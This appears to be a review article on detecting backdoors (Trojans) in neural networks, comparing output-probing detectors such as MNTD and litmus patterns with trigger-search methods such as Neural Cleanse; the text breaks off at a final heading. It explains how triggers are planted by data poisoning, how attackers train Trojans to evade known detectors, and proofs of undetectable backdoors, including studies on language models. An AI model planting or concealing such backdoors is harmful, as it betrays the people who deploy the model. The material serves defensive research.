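# Detecting Neural Network Trojans: Stimulating Outputs Compared with Searching for Triggers

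## Trojans, triggers and two ways of looking for them

A neural network Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works about as well as one without a Trojan. The name comes from computer security, where a Trojan is a harmful program inside a useful one.

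Training a large network takes more data and hardware than most organisations own, so many pay another company to train one or download one that a stranger has trained. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) illustrates the risk with an access control system. The designer buys a face-recognition network from a vendor who has trained it to mistake a spy's face for that of an authorised person. The designer can test the network only on the faces of authorised people, which it recognises correctly.

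Defenders can test a suspect model by feeding it inputs and judging its outputs, or they can try to recover the trigger itself. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) criticized earlier detectors for relying on "stimulating the given model to incorrect outputs", which they said limited speed and effectiveness. They proposed a faster search for the trigger, extending their 2021 detector TAD. Specialists disagree about what "stimulating" covers, so whether the criticism is fair depends on that definition as well as on measured detection rates.

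### A patch on a stop sign

The best-known demonstration of a Trojan uses traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of US signs, each sign marked with a box and labelled as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies. This method, called data poisoning, leaves the network's architecture as the buyer specified it.

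Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels. Most of the images train the network to read signs normally, but it can match the labels on the altered copies only if a yellow square overrides everything else about a stop sign. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that reads the sign and one that looks for the square, with a final layer that overrides the first network's answer when the second finds the square. A buyer would notice an added network, but poisoned training puts both functions into one set of weights. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their trained sign models that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

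A network trained without a Trojan classified 90.0 per cent of clean signs correctly, and the network with the yellow-square Trojan 89.3 per cent. With the square in place, the Trojaned network classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that produce the planted behaviour. "Speed limit" is the target class, the wrong label that the attacker chose. The attack success rate was 94.2 per cent when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb and 93.7 per cent when it was a flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

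The averages hide differences between classes. Under the yellow-square Trojan, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 82.9 per cent, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0 to 93.3 per cent. Someone comparing the network with a Trojan-free version might have questioned the drop on speed-limit signs. But a buyer normally has no such version, as Liu and colleagues point out, and slightly lower accuracy on one class is not unusual in a classifier.

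The attacker needs to poison only a small share of the training data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the attack worked when altered images made up only a tenth of the training set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded with 0.005 per cent. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested Trojan detectors. An attacker can also plant a Trojan without poisoning data. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) lists five places where an attacker can work: the dataset, the model, individual neurons, the software libraries and the hardware.

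### Kinds of trigger

Some triggers work on images of every class. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, give the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as one privileged employee. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of attack universal, and they call an attack constrained if its trigger works only on chosen source classes.

The yellow square is somewhere between the two. Gu and colleagues changed labels only on stop signs, and reported the attack's success only on stop signs. A network trained this way might well have learned that a yellow square means "speed limit" on any sign. To make a trigger specific to one class, the builders of the TrojAI test models also pasted it onto images of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

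This difference can greatly increase the computation a detector needs. A universal trigger makes the model give images of every class the same label, so a defender can check, for each label, whether a single change produces that label for all images. A model with 25 classes needs 25 checks. If the trigger may affect just one source class, the defender has to check every pair of source and target, or 25 × 24 = 600 pairs. Some Trojans have no single target. In the "all-to-all" attack that Gu and colleagues tried on digits, the trigger makes the model label each digit as the next one up.

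Triggers also differ in form. The yellow square is a patch, which replaces the pixels in one small region. Zhang and colleagues looked for patches that are single-colour polygons with up to twelve sides, at an unknown place on the foreground object. A filter trigger changes the colour of every pixel, as a sepia filter does, so it has no location to find. Reese and colleagues used filters in the TrojAI tests partly because many detection methods assume that the trigger is compact. They also built patches that work only at a certain spot on the image, or only in a certain colour. A trigger can also be an entire input rather than something added to one. Liu and colleagues, for example, used printed 4s as triggers for a model meant to read handwriting.

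### What the defender has to go on

A detector must decide whether a trained model contains a Trojan, given the model and perhaps a few clean samples. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the defender has some clean example images but no access to the training data, and does not know the trigger's shape, size, colour, angle or position. A poisoned model may have one source class or two, or every class may be a source. Zhang and colleagues want a verdict before anyone uses the model. Jin and colleagues treat removing a Trojan as a separate problem, which they call defence.

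Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, distinguish this model-level task from two related ones. Input-level detection checks whether a given input will set off a Trojan, and dataset-level detection checks whether someone has poisoned a training set. A method can be excellent for one of these tasks and useless for another. For instance, a buyer who never receives the training set can't use dataset-level detection.

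The defender's level of access to the model also matters a good deal. Xu and colleagues define black-box access as being able only to send the model inputs and read the probability it assigns to each class. A defender with white-box access also knows the model's structure and weights. They can use the weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how each output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and then use the gradient to improve a candidate patch step by step. A defender without the gradient must either test candidates by trial and error or estimate the gradient from many queries, which takes longer.

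Whether a detection method has black-box or white-box access does not determine whether it judges outputs or looks for triggers. Zhang and colleagues' method looks for triggers with only black-box access, as does DeBackdoor. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), DeBackdoor searches a large space of shapes, patches and blended patterns, using clean samples that amount to less than one per cent of the training data.

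### Two scores for a detector

A detector usually estimates the probability that a model contains a Trojan. Researchers grade these estimates in two main ways.

AUC, short for area under the curve, depends only on how a detector's scores rank the models. It is the share of all pairs of one Trojaned and one clean model in which the Trojaned model has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

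Cross-entropy loss grades the probabilities themselves. If the detector gives model *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a Trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, then over *n* models

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ) ].

For any given model, only one of the two terms counts, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A lower loss is better, and confident errors increase it most. If the model is clean, a detector score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, a score of 0.999 gives 6.9, and a score of exactly 1 gives an infinite loss, although all three are the same wrong verdict.

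Suppose that two detectors, A and B, score the same four models.

| Model | Truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trojaned | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | clean | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Trojaned | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | clean | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both detectors put the models in the same order. Of the four pairs of a Trojaned and a clean model, they rank three correctly and one incorrectly (model 3 ranks below model 2), so both have an AUC of 0.75. But A's loss is 0.57 and B's is 1.96, because B made its two mistakes with near certainty. B's loss is higher than the 0.69 of a detector that always answers 0.5, even though B ranks models well above chance.

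Gaps of this kind appeared in the TrojAI tests. In the second image round, in August 2020, a detector from Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 0.71 and a loss of 6.19. In a 2024 round on models that classify network traffic, a detector from the research institute SRI also had an AUC of 0.71, but a loss of 0.65. The detectors were tested on different sets of models, so the equal AUCs are a coincidence, but they show that detectors with the same AUC can have very different losses. TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure. Reese and colleagues recall that the competing teams then spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, and learned to clip extreme values so that no single error could ruin a result. The programme eventually switched to AUC to reward detectors for telling Trojaned models from clean ones.

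That was a sensible change for a contest, but AUC does not provide the cut-off score that a buyer needs to decide whether to reject a single model, with no others to rank it against. A detector whose scores run high on one kind of network and low on another can have a good AUC within each kind and still have no single cut-off that works for both.

### Output stimulation and trigger search

In output stimulation, the defender feeds inputs to the suspect model and judges it by its outputs, without trying to recover a trigger. One example is Xu and colleagues' detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender first trains a collection of small models for the same task, called shadow models, some clean and some with Trojans of many kinds. The defender then takes random inputs as initial queries and adjusts them together with a second classifier, until that classifier can distinguish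 clean shadow models from Trojaned ones by their outputs. The suspect model then receives the same queries, ten of them in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, and the classifier turns its outputs into a score. For the traffic-sign network, the defender would get a score but no information about the yellow-square trigger.

In trigger search, the defender looks for a change to the input that makes the suspect model misbehave as a Trojaned model would, then judges the model by what the search finds. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector, uses optimisation to find, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. It flags the model if one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest. For the traffic-sign network, a successful search would produce something like a small square that makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

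Both methods feed inputs to a model and read its outputs, but they give the defender different evidence. The defender can test a recovered trigger directly by pasting it onto new images and counting how many change class. A score from output stimulation cannot be checked this way, so the defender has to trust that the suspect model resembles the examples on which the score is based.

MNTD is a borderline case that belongs with output stimulation, although it optimises its inputs as a trigger search does. The optimisation runs on the shadow models, before the suspect model arrives, to find queries that separate the two groups. None of these queries has to make a model misbehave.

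Zhang and colleagues' own method raises the opposite difficulty, because it can be described as stimulating the model to incorrect outputs, the approach they criticise. It sends the suspect model images with various polygons and filters on them and checks whether the predictions lean heavily towards one class. It counts as trigger search because each polygon is a candidate trigger and the verdict depends on finding one that works.

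STRIP, the method of Gao and colleagues, is harder to classify. It runs while the model is in use. The system makes many copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image from a held-out set, and classifies the blends. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a digit model whose Trojan makes it classify any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. When they blend a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions vary. When they add the square to the same 8 and repeat the blends, the model predicts 7 every time. The system measures this variation as entropy, which is low when the predictions agree, and flags an input if its entropy falls below a set boundary. With the boundary set to reject one clean input in a hundred, fewer than one in a hundred inputs containing the trigger went undetected overall across three image datasets.

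STRIP does not try to recover a trigger, so its method is a form of output stimulation. However, it tests inputs rather than models. Gao and colleagues reasonably infer from a flagged input that the model very probably has a Trojan, but this inference is possible only after somebody uses the trigger. A buyer who inspected the traffic-sign network before installing it, using only clean photographs, would get varied predictions from every blend and could not tell whether the network had a Trojan. STRIP's detection rates therefore measure how often it catches inputs with triggers, and are not comparable with the rates at which other methods catch models with Trojans.

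In a more recent example, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two ways of probing six fine-tuned language models, by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next input and by repeating one prompt. The loops set off planted behaviour in 19.2 per cent of the combinations of prompt and model. Repetition did so in 0.8 per cent, a single combination whose prompt, a plea for help with lost credentials, was already close in meaning to the trigger. A loop can evidently move close to a trigger without anyone guiding it there. This method is also output stimulation, because the tester recognises the Trojan by the behaviour and does not isolate the phrase that caused it.

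### Why the label matters

Much of the literature groups these methods differently. Zhang and colleagues use "stimulating" for earlier attempts to reconstruct the trigger, and Neural Cleanse is one of the methods they go on to criticise. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, define output-based detectors as those that inspect a model's outputs on random or perturbed inputs. They include MNTD, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a later relative of Neural Cleanse. This grouping follows from their definition, since an image with an optimised patch is a perturbed input. But they also say output-based detectors are practical mainly because of black-box access, which fits Neural Cleanse badly. Zhang and colleagues call it a white-box method, and a comparison table by Xu and colleagues marks it as unable to work with black-box access. (Xiaojun Xu and Bo Li worked on both that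 table and *Game of Trojans*.) *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* also groups "dynamic probing" with trigger inversion, in contrast to methods that inspect the model's structure.

Reese and colleagues use the term "trigger inversion" for reconstructing a trigger using gradients. They contrast it with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running any inputs. Their term is the closest to trigger search as defined above, though they apply it more broadly in practice. Their chapter on trigger inversion includes an SRI detector for game-playing agents that measures how sensitive an agent's choices are to small changes in ordinary observations. They acknowledge that this detector does not explicitly invert a trigger, but the chapter's results table nevertheless lists SRI's AUCs of 1.00 in two rounds with such agents.

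From here on, output stimulation has the narrow meaning, and Neural Cleanse counts as trigger search. This choice affects which method much of the evidence supports. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to have been arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests. If Neural Cleanse and its descendants counted as output stimulation, that success would be evidence for stimulation, and Zhang and colleagues' complaint would only be a claim that one way of searching is quicker than another. Under the narrow meaning, the same success is evidence that searching for triggers works. The distinction also matters for results against attackers who know the detector. Sahabandu and colleagues report that a Trojan trained to avoid detection got past all four of their output-based detectors, but only one of these uses output stimulation. Two others search for triggers, and the fourth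 screens inputs.

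## Why a model's outputs seldom reveal a Trojan

The case against output stimulation comes down to a short argument:

1. Without the trigger, a Trojaned model answers like a clean one.
2. Inputs chosen without knowledge of the trigger almost never contain it.
3. So the model's outputs on those inputs carry little evidence of a Trojan.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on held-out data, but a sample of ordinary applications reveals almost nothing about inputs that hardly ever occur. The company can make the model approve any application in which the requested amount ends in certain digits, and then sell that secret to applicants.

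The small probability that a blind query contains the trigger can be calculated, but it takes experiments to find out whether a Trojaned model answers like a clean one. Experiments show that this depends on the inputs.

### Counting blind queries

Suppose that each query activates the Trojan with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *m* queries all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and at least one succeeds with probability

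1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

For a 95 per cent chance of success, the tester needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) queries. When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

A trigger might consist of four greyscale pixels in the corner of an image, each with 256 possible values. If the model reacts only to the exact values, a random image activates the Trojan with probability 1/256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. A tester would need about 13 billion random queries for a 95% chance of activating it. If the trigger is an exact patch of five by five pixels in full colour, the tester would need about 10¹⁸¹ queries.

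Real triggers usually tolerate some variation. Gu and colleagues' network, for instance, reacted to a photograph of a real Post-it note. If the four-pixel Trojan works whenever all four pixels are in the brightest quarter of their range, then *p* is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, and about 770 random images are enough. But this tolerance helps little with a larger trigger. If 25 greyscale pixels must all be in their brightest quarter, the tester needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ queries.

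Testing with ordinary photographs instead of random images is even less likely to reveal the Trojan, because *p* is then the share of photographs that happen to contain the trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that almost none contain. By the same formula, if 3,000 photographs produce no misbehaviour, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that *p* is below one in a thousand. A low *p* does not protect the buyer, because the attacker will put the trigger in place deliberately.

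Zhang and colleagues object that earlier detectors don't use the fact that a trigger's pixels usually lie close together. Testing with random images doesn't use it at all. A tester who does use it, by pasting compact patches onto clean images, has begun to search for the trigger.

Every classifier makes mistakes, so one odd answer does not prove that there is a Trojan, and the tester has to try each candidate trigger on several images. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) gives a formula for how many candidates and images are enough. If one candidate in 256 works, and every candidate's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above or below the cut-off for "working", then 945 candidates with 141 images each, or about 133,000 queries, are enough for 95 per cent confidence. A cleverer procedure might need fewer.

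However, a tester can use earlier answers to choose later queries. Hwang and Seok constructed two artificial families of 48 Trojaned models each. In both families, every candidate trigger succeeds equally often, and every query returns each label equally often. In one family, wrong answers other than the target class narrow down the remaining possibilities efficiently, and the best strategy finds a working trigger within 5 queries. In the other family, the best strategy can take 15. A tester who sees only whether the model chose the target class needs up to 47 queries in either family. Hwang and Seok's tester knows all 48 possible models in advance, which no real buyer does. Still, the example shows that the rare-trigger argument is incomplete, because a query that doesn't activate the Trojan can still help the tester find a trigger.

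### What a Trojan changes when the trigger is absent

Trojaned models are about as accurate as clean ones. Xu and colleagues trained hundreds of models on two datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Clean models classified 98.5 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 98.4 and 98.2 per cent for the two kinds of Trojaned model. On CIFAR-10, clean models scored 61.3 per cent and Trojaned ones 61.2 and 59.5 per cent.

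A classifier returns a score for every class, but accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Planting a Trojan changes weights that also process ordinary inputs, so it can shift the scores for those inputs without changing the top class.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, tested whether a model's outputs on random noise reveal a Trojan. They fed noise images to clean and Trojaned networks, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by their output scores, and tested it on networks it had not seen. The triggers were patches of at least five by five pixels, so the chance that the noise contained one was negligible. On MNIST, a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94, so the outputs of clean and Trojaned models differed there even without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, the AUC was between 0.50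 and 0.68, not much better than guessing.

The MNIST result is also partly due to heavy poisoning. By default, Kolouri and colleagues trained their Trojaned networks on one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When they reduced this to one in a hundred, detection with noise images fell to almost 60 per cent. Random noise therefore reveals little beyond crude Trojans in simple models.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

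Noise may be a poor choice of input, so Kolouri and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the inputs. They first trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, half of them with Trojans. Each Trojan made the network assign images from one source class to one target class, and its trigger came from a set of 20 small hand-made patches.

The detector starts with up to ten images and feeds them to each network in the training group. It joins each network's scores into one list, which has 100 numbers if there are ten images and ten classes. A simple classifier turns the list into a probability that the network has a Trojan. The optimiser then adjusts both the classifier's weights and the pixels of the images to reduce the error in this probability. After many rounds, the images have become "litmus patterns", on which clean and Trojaned networks give different scores.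 To examine a new network, the defender feeds it the finished patterns and runs the classifier on its scores.

Kolouri and colleagues tested the patterns on networks whose triggers had not appeared in training. They compared the patterns' AUCs with those of noise images and of a simplified version of Neural Cleanse that was given the trigger's size.

| Dataset and type of network | Ten noise images | Simplified Neural Cleanse | Ten litmus patterns |
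|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.58 | not run | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | not run | 0.92 |

The patterns and the noise images were used with the same kind of classifier, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the choice of inputs. On MNIST, detection with the patterns stayed above 95 per cent when the poisoning was light, while detection with noise dropped to about 60 per cent.

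It is not obvious which premise of the rare-trigger argument fails here. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a Trojaned network is likely to react to some part of it. If they are right, the detector succeeds because its inputs contain something close to the trigger, and a Trojaned model may still behave like a clean one when its input contains nothing similar. The test triggers were new, so the patterns cannot have copied them. But all the triggers came from the same set of 20, and a collage of ten small patches could easily resemble another ten. Even changing only the size of the trigger made detection somewhat worse. Patterns trained on seven-by-seven triggers detected five-by-five ones with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80.

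Checking a traffic-sign network takes about 20 milliseconds with the patterns and about 30 minutes with the simplified Neural Cleanse, which has to try every pair of source and target classes. However, preparing the patterns requires training up to 2,000 networks first. An attacker who has the patterns and the classifier can train a Trojaned network to evade the detector by adding a penalty whenever the detector would flag it. Kolouri and colleagues found that such networks got past the detector, although their scores still formed a group distinct from those of clean networks.

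### MNTD and its sampled Trojans

A detector trained on 20 hand-made triggers may learn little about others. Xu and colleagues designed MNTD to train on a much wider range of randomly generated triggers. As with the litmus patterns, the defender tunes the queries together with a classifier, in this case a small neural network called the meta-classifier. This tuning requires gradients through the shadow models, which the defender can compute because those models are the defender's own.

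In the experiments, the defender trained 2,048 clean shadow models from different random starting weights, using a clean dataset 2 per cent the size of the full training set. The defender trained another 2,048 on poisoned versions of the same dataset, drawing a Trojan at random for each model.

These random Trojans determine what the detector can learn. Xu and colleagues describe a Trojaned input *x*′ by the formula

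*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − *α*)*t* + *αx*),

where *x* is the clean input, *m* marks the pixels that the trigger covers, *t* is the trigger's pattern and *α* is its transparency. When *α* is 0, the pattern replaces the pixels completely, as the yellow square did. When *m* covers the whole image and *α* is 0.9, the trigger is a faint overlay. The defender draws *m*, *t*, *α*, the target class and the share of poisoned data (between 5 and 50 per cent) afresh for every model. On images, four out of five triggers are squares between two and five pixels wide, and the fifth covers the whole image.

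The detector can work even when its shadow models are inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, it worked although the clean shadow models classified only 39 per cent of images correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the models under test. The table gives AUCs for five tasks. Neural Cleanse cannot handle the last two, which have only two classes. The final two columns are for MNTD-robust, a version designed to withstand attackers who know about the detector.

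| Task | Trigger | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | MNTD-robust | MNTD-robust, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | local | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Digits (MNIST) | overlay | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | local | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | overlay | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands | local | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
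| Spoken commands | overlay | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity use | local | 0.98 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use | overlay | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | phrase | 0.89 | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |

MNTD beat Neural Cleanse on all six tests where both methods applied, and averaged 0.97 over all nine tests. For film reviews, it required more than strict black-box access. Words are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually, so Xu and colleagues instead tuned the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, which a defender has to feed directly into the suspect model.

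The comparison also favoured MNTD because the Trojans under test came from almost the same distribution as those in its shadow models, although no exact setting appeared in both. Neural Cleanse had no comparable training. Xu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar Trojans are therefore more informative. With triggers shaped like an apple, a heart or a watermark, MNTD's AUC stayed between 0.89 and 1.00. With all-to-all Trojans, which no shadow model had, its AUC was at least 0.98 on all three tasks, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the two it could be applied to. MNTD also detected Trojans that an attacker had planted by altering a finished model, with AUCs of 1.00 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. It did less well on models that distinguish dogs from cats, whose architecture was missing from the shadow models. Its AUC there was between 0.81 and 0.90, though Xu and colleagues used far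 fewer shadow models for this test to save time.

These results make it hard to maintain that a model's outputs contain little evidence of a Trojan. But Xu and colleagues also tried a version that learned only from clean shadow models and flagged anything unusual, and its results were uneven. It reached AUCs of 0.94 and 1.00 on electricity use but did no better than chance on film reviews and on digits with an overlay trigger. The choice of queries also matters, as the AUC dropped by as much as 30 points when they left the ten queries random. Trojaned models evidently differ from clean ones in their outputs, but on most inputs the difference is too small or irregular for a defender to recognise without having seen Trojans before.

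Preparing MNTD for MNIST took about 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of it spent training shadow models. Checking each suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so MNTD takes less total time after about 860 models. It therefore suits a marketplace that checks many models for one task, but not a buyer with a single model. The defender must also repeat the preparation for every new task, and larger networks make each shadow model slower to train. Digit classifiers train in 12 seconds, but few buyers could afford to train thousands of copies of a large modern network.

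### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who has MNTD's queries and meta-classifier can train the Trojaned model to lower the meta-classifier's score. Xu and colleagues found that this always works against the plain version of MNTD and barely reduces the model's accuracy or the attack's success rate.

In MNTD-robust, the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights, leaves them fixed, and tunes only the queries to suit them. The defender can reuse the shadow models, so repeating this for each inspection takes only modest computation. The attacker knows the procedure but not the random weights, so they must train against a meta-classifier with their own weights. Across the nine tests, the average AUC against this attacker was 0.89, and the lowest was 0.76, on CIFAR-10 with overlay triggers.

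That is a good result against the attack that Xu and colleagues tried, but it is weaker evidence about other informed attackers, who might train against many random meta-classifiers at once or avoid the detector in another way. Sahabandu and colleagues later trained a Trojan to avoid detection, and it got past MNTD.

### Detectors that need no Trojaned examples

MNTD performed worse in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark has five image datasets and eight kinds of attack, some with triggers that vary from image to image. MNTD classified 58.1 per cent of models correctly when the Trojan had a single target class, and 23.8 per cent when it was all-to-all.

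The second figure, 23.8 per cent, is strange. Half of the models were clean, so a detector that called every model clean would score 50 per cent. A badly chosen cut-off can't explain the result, because a detector that ranks Trojaned models above clean ones scores at least 50 per cent on a balanced set, whatever the cut-off. MNTD must have given clean models the higher scores, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for all-to-all Trojans. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1 per cent on the same models, so the benchmark may be the cause. The 58.1 per cent figure is easier to believe, and it suggests that training on sampled Trojans does not prepare MNTD for every kind of trigger.

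Mirzaei and colleagues' own detector, TRODO, uses no Trojaned examples. It is based on the idea that a Trojan leaves "blind spots", regions where the model confidently assigns a class to inputs unlike anything in its clean training data. The defender distorts clean images until they no longer show a recognisable object, and records the model's confidence, the probability it gives its top class. The defender then uses the model's gradients to change each image slightly in the direction that most raises this confidence, and measures the rise. A large average rise indicates a Trojan. To decide how much change to allow and how large a rise is suspicious, the defender trains a clean reference model.

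TRODO is close to trigger search because it optimises changes to input images on the suspect model, and Mirzaei and colleagues say that such a change would ideally recreate the trigger. But TRODO never checks whether the change works as a trigger on other images, and judges the model only by the rise in confidence. It also needs white-box access.

On the benchmark, TRODO correctly classified 90.7 per cent of models for single-target Trojans and 87.5 per cent for all-to-all ones. Without any clean images from the model's own task, both figures were about 79 per cent. On the TrojAI models, its lead was smaller or absent. K-Arm, a trigger search, was more accurate in three of the five rounds where both ran (91.3 against 86.2 per cent in the earliest). TRODO was slightly more accurate in the other two and faster in all five. In round 11, the most recent that Mirzaei and colleagues tried, its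 accuracy was 61.3 per cent. When they trained Trojaned models to keep the rise in confidence small, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-all Trojans fell from 87.5 to 75.9 per cent.

An image classifier usually has a long first part, which turns the image into a list of features, and a short final part, the head, which turns the features into class scores. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present HTell in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. This detector also uses random inputs, but it skips the first part and feeds random feature lists directly to the head. They reason that a Trojan tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random points should land there unusually often or produce unusually high scores for that class. If the scores concentrate on one class, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target. The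 method needs no images, gradients or shadow models.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 Trojaned models, covering 21 kinds of attack, and more than 700 clean ones. It flagged 99.03 per cent of the Trojaned models and 2.11 per cent of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. These results are strong evidence that many Trojans change how the head responds to random features, and so change the model's behaviour even without a trigger. Kolouri and colleagues' noise images may have revealed so little because the first part of a network maps most noise to a narrow range of features.

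A buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot use HTell, because it needs access to the model's head. Its false-positive rate of 2 per cent also matters when Trojans are rare. If one model in a hundred in an online collection had a Trojan, HTell would flag about 99 Trojaned models and 209 clean ones in every 10,000, so about two out of three flagged models would be clean.

### Trojans that no query can find

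Every detector described so far depends on an assumption about the Trojans it will encounter. For MNTD, the assumption is that they resemble its sampled ones; for TRODO, that they leave blind spots; and for HTell, that they enlarge a region. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

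Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. A coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a fixed share of the training data with poisoned samples. The detector receives the trained model and some clean samples, and must determine whether the training data was poisoned. They define a universal detector as one whose error stays below a set level for every possible distribution of clean data and every sufficiently different distribution of poisoned data. If the number of possible data points is infinite, no such detector exists, because for any detector there is some combination of clean data and Trojan on which it does no better than guessing.

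When the number of possible data points is finite, a universal detector can exist only if the training set is large enough. For images the size of MNIST's, Pichler and colleagues calculate that an error of at most 10 per cent requires at least about 10⁹⁴² training examples. The limit holds even for a detector that has the whole training set and knows the distribution of clean data exactly, so it applies to trigger search as much as to output stimulation. Xu and colleagues say that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attacker's strategy. The theorem implies that this cannot be literally true if MNTD works, and MNTD does assume that Trojans follow the formula from which it draws its own. Pichler and colleagues add that their theorem does not prevent detectors from working in particular cases, and many do.

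The theorem by itself allows that each Trojan might be detectable by some method. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure a dishonest trainer can produce a Trojaned model that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that they exist, though nobody has proved it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the trainer's secret key, an efficient tester cannot find even one input on which the two models give different answers.

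The rare-trigger argument holds completely for these Trojans. But the result does not favour trigger search over output stimulation, because no efficient tester can find a working trigger, even with access to the weights. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe Trojans for two simple types of network that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, remain hidden from efficient tests with full access to the weights.

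The result proves that such Trojans are possible, but not that an ordinary Trojan, planted by training on mislabelled images, is one of them. The AUCs reported by Kolouri and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues show that many ordinary Trojans are not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains part of the difference. An attacker who poisons training data relies on the model learning to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could train a recogniser the same way. If the rule that defines the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well.

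Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When learning the rule amounted to solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. However, the proof covers reconstructing the trigger's rule, not detecting that a Trojan exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of inputs that do and do not activate the Trojan. The buyer of the traffic-sign network has no inputs that activate the Trojan, and could not collect any without first finding a trigger.

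## Finding a trigger by optimisation

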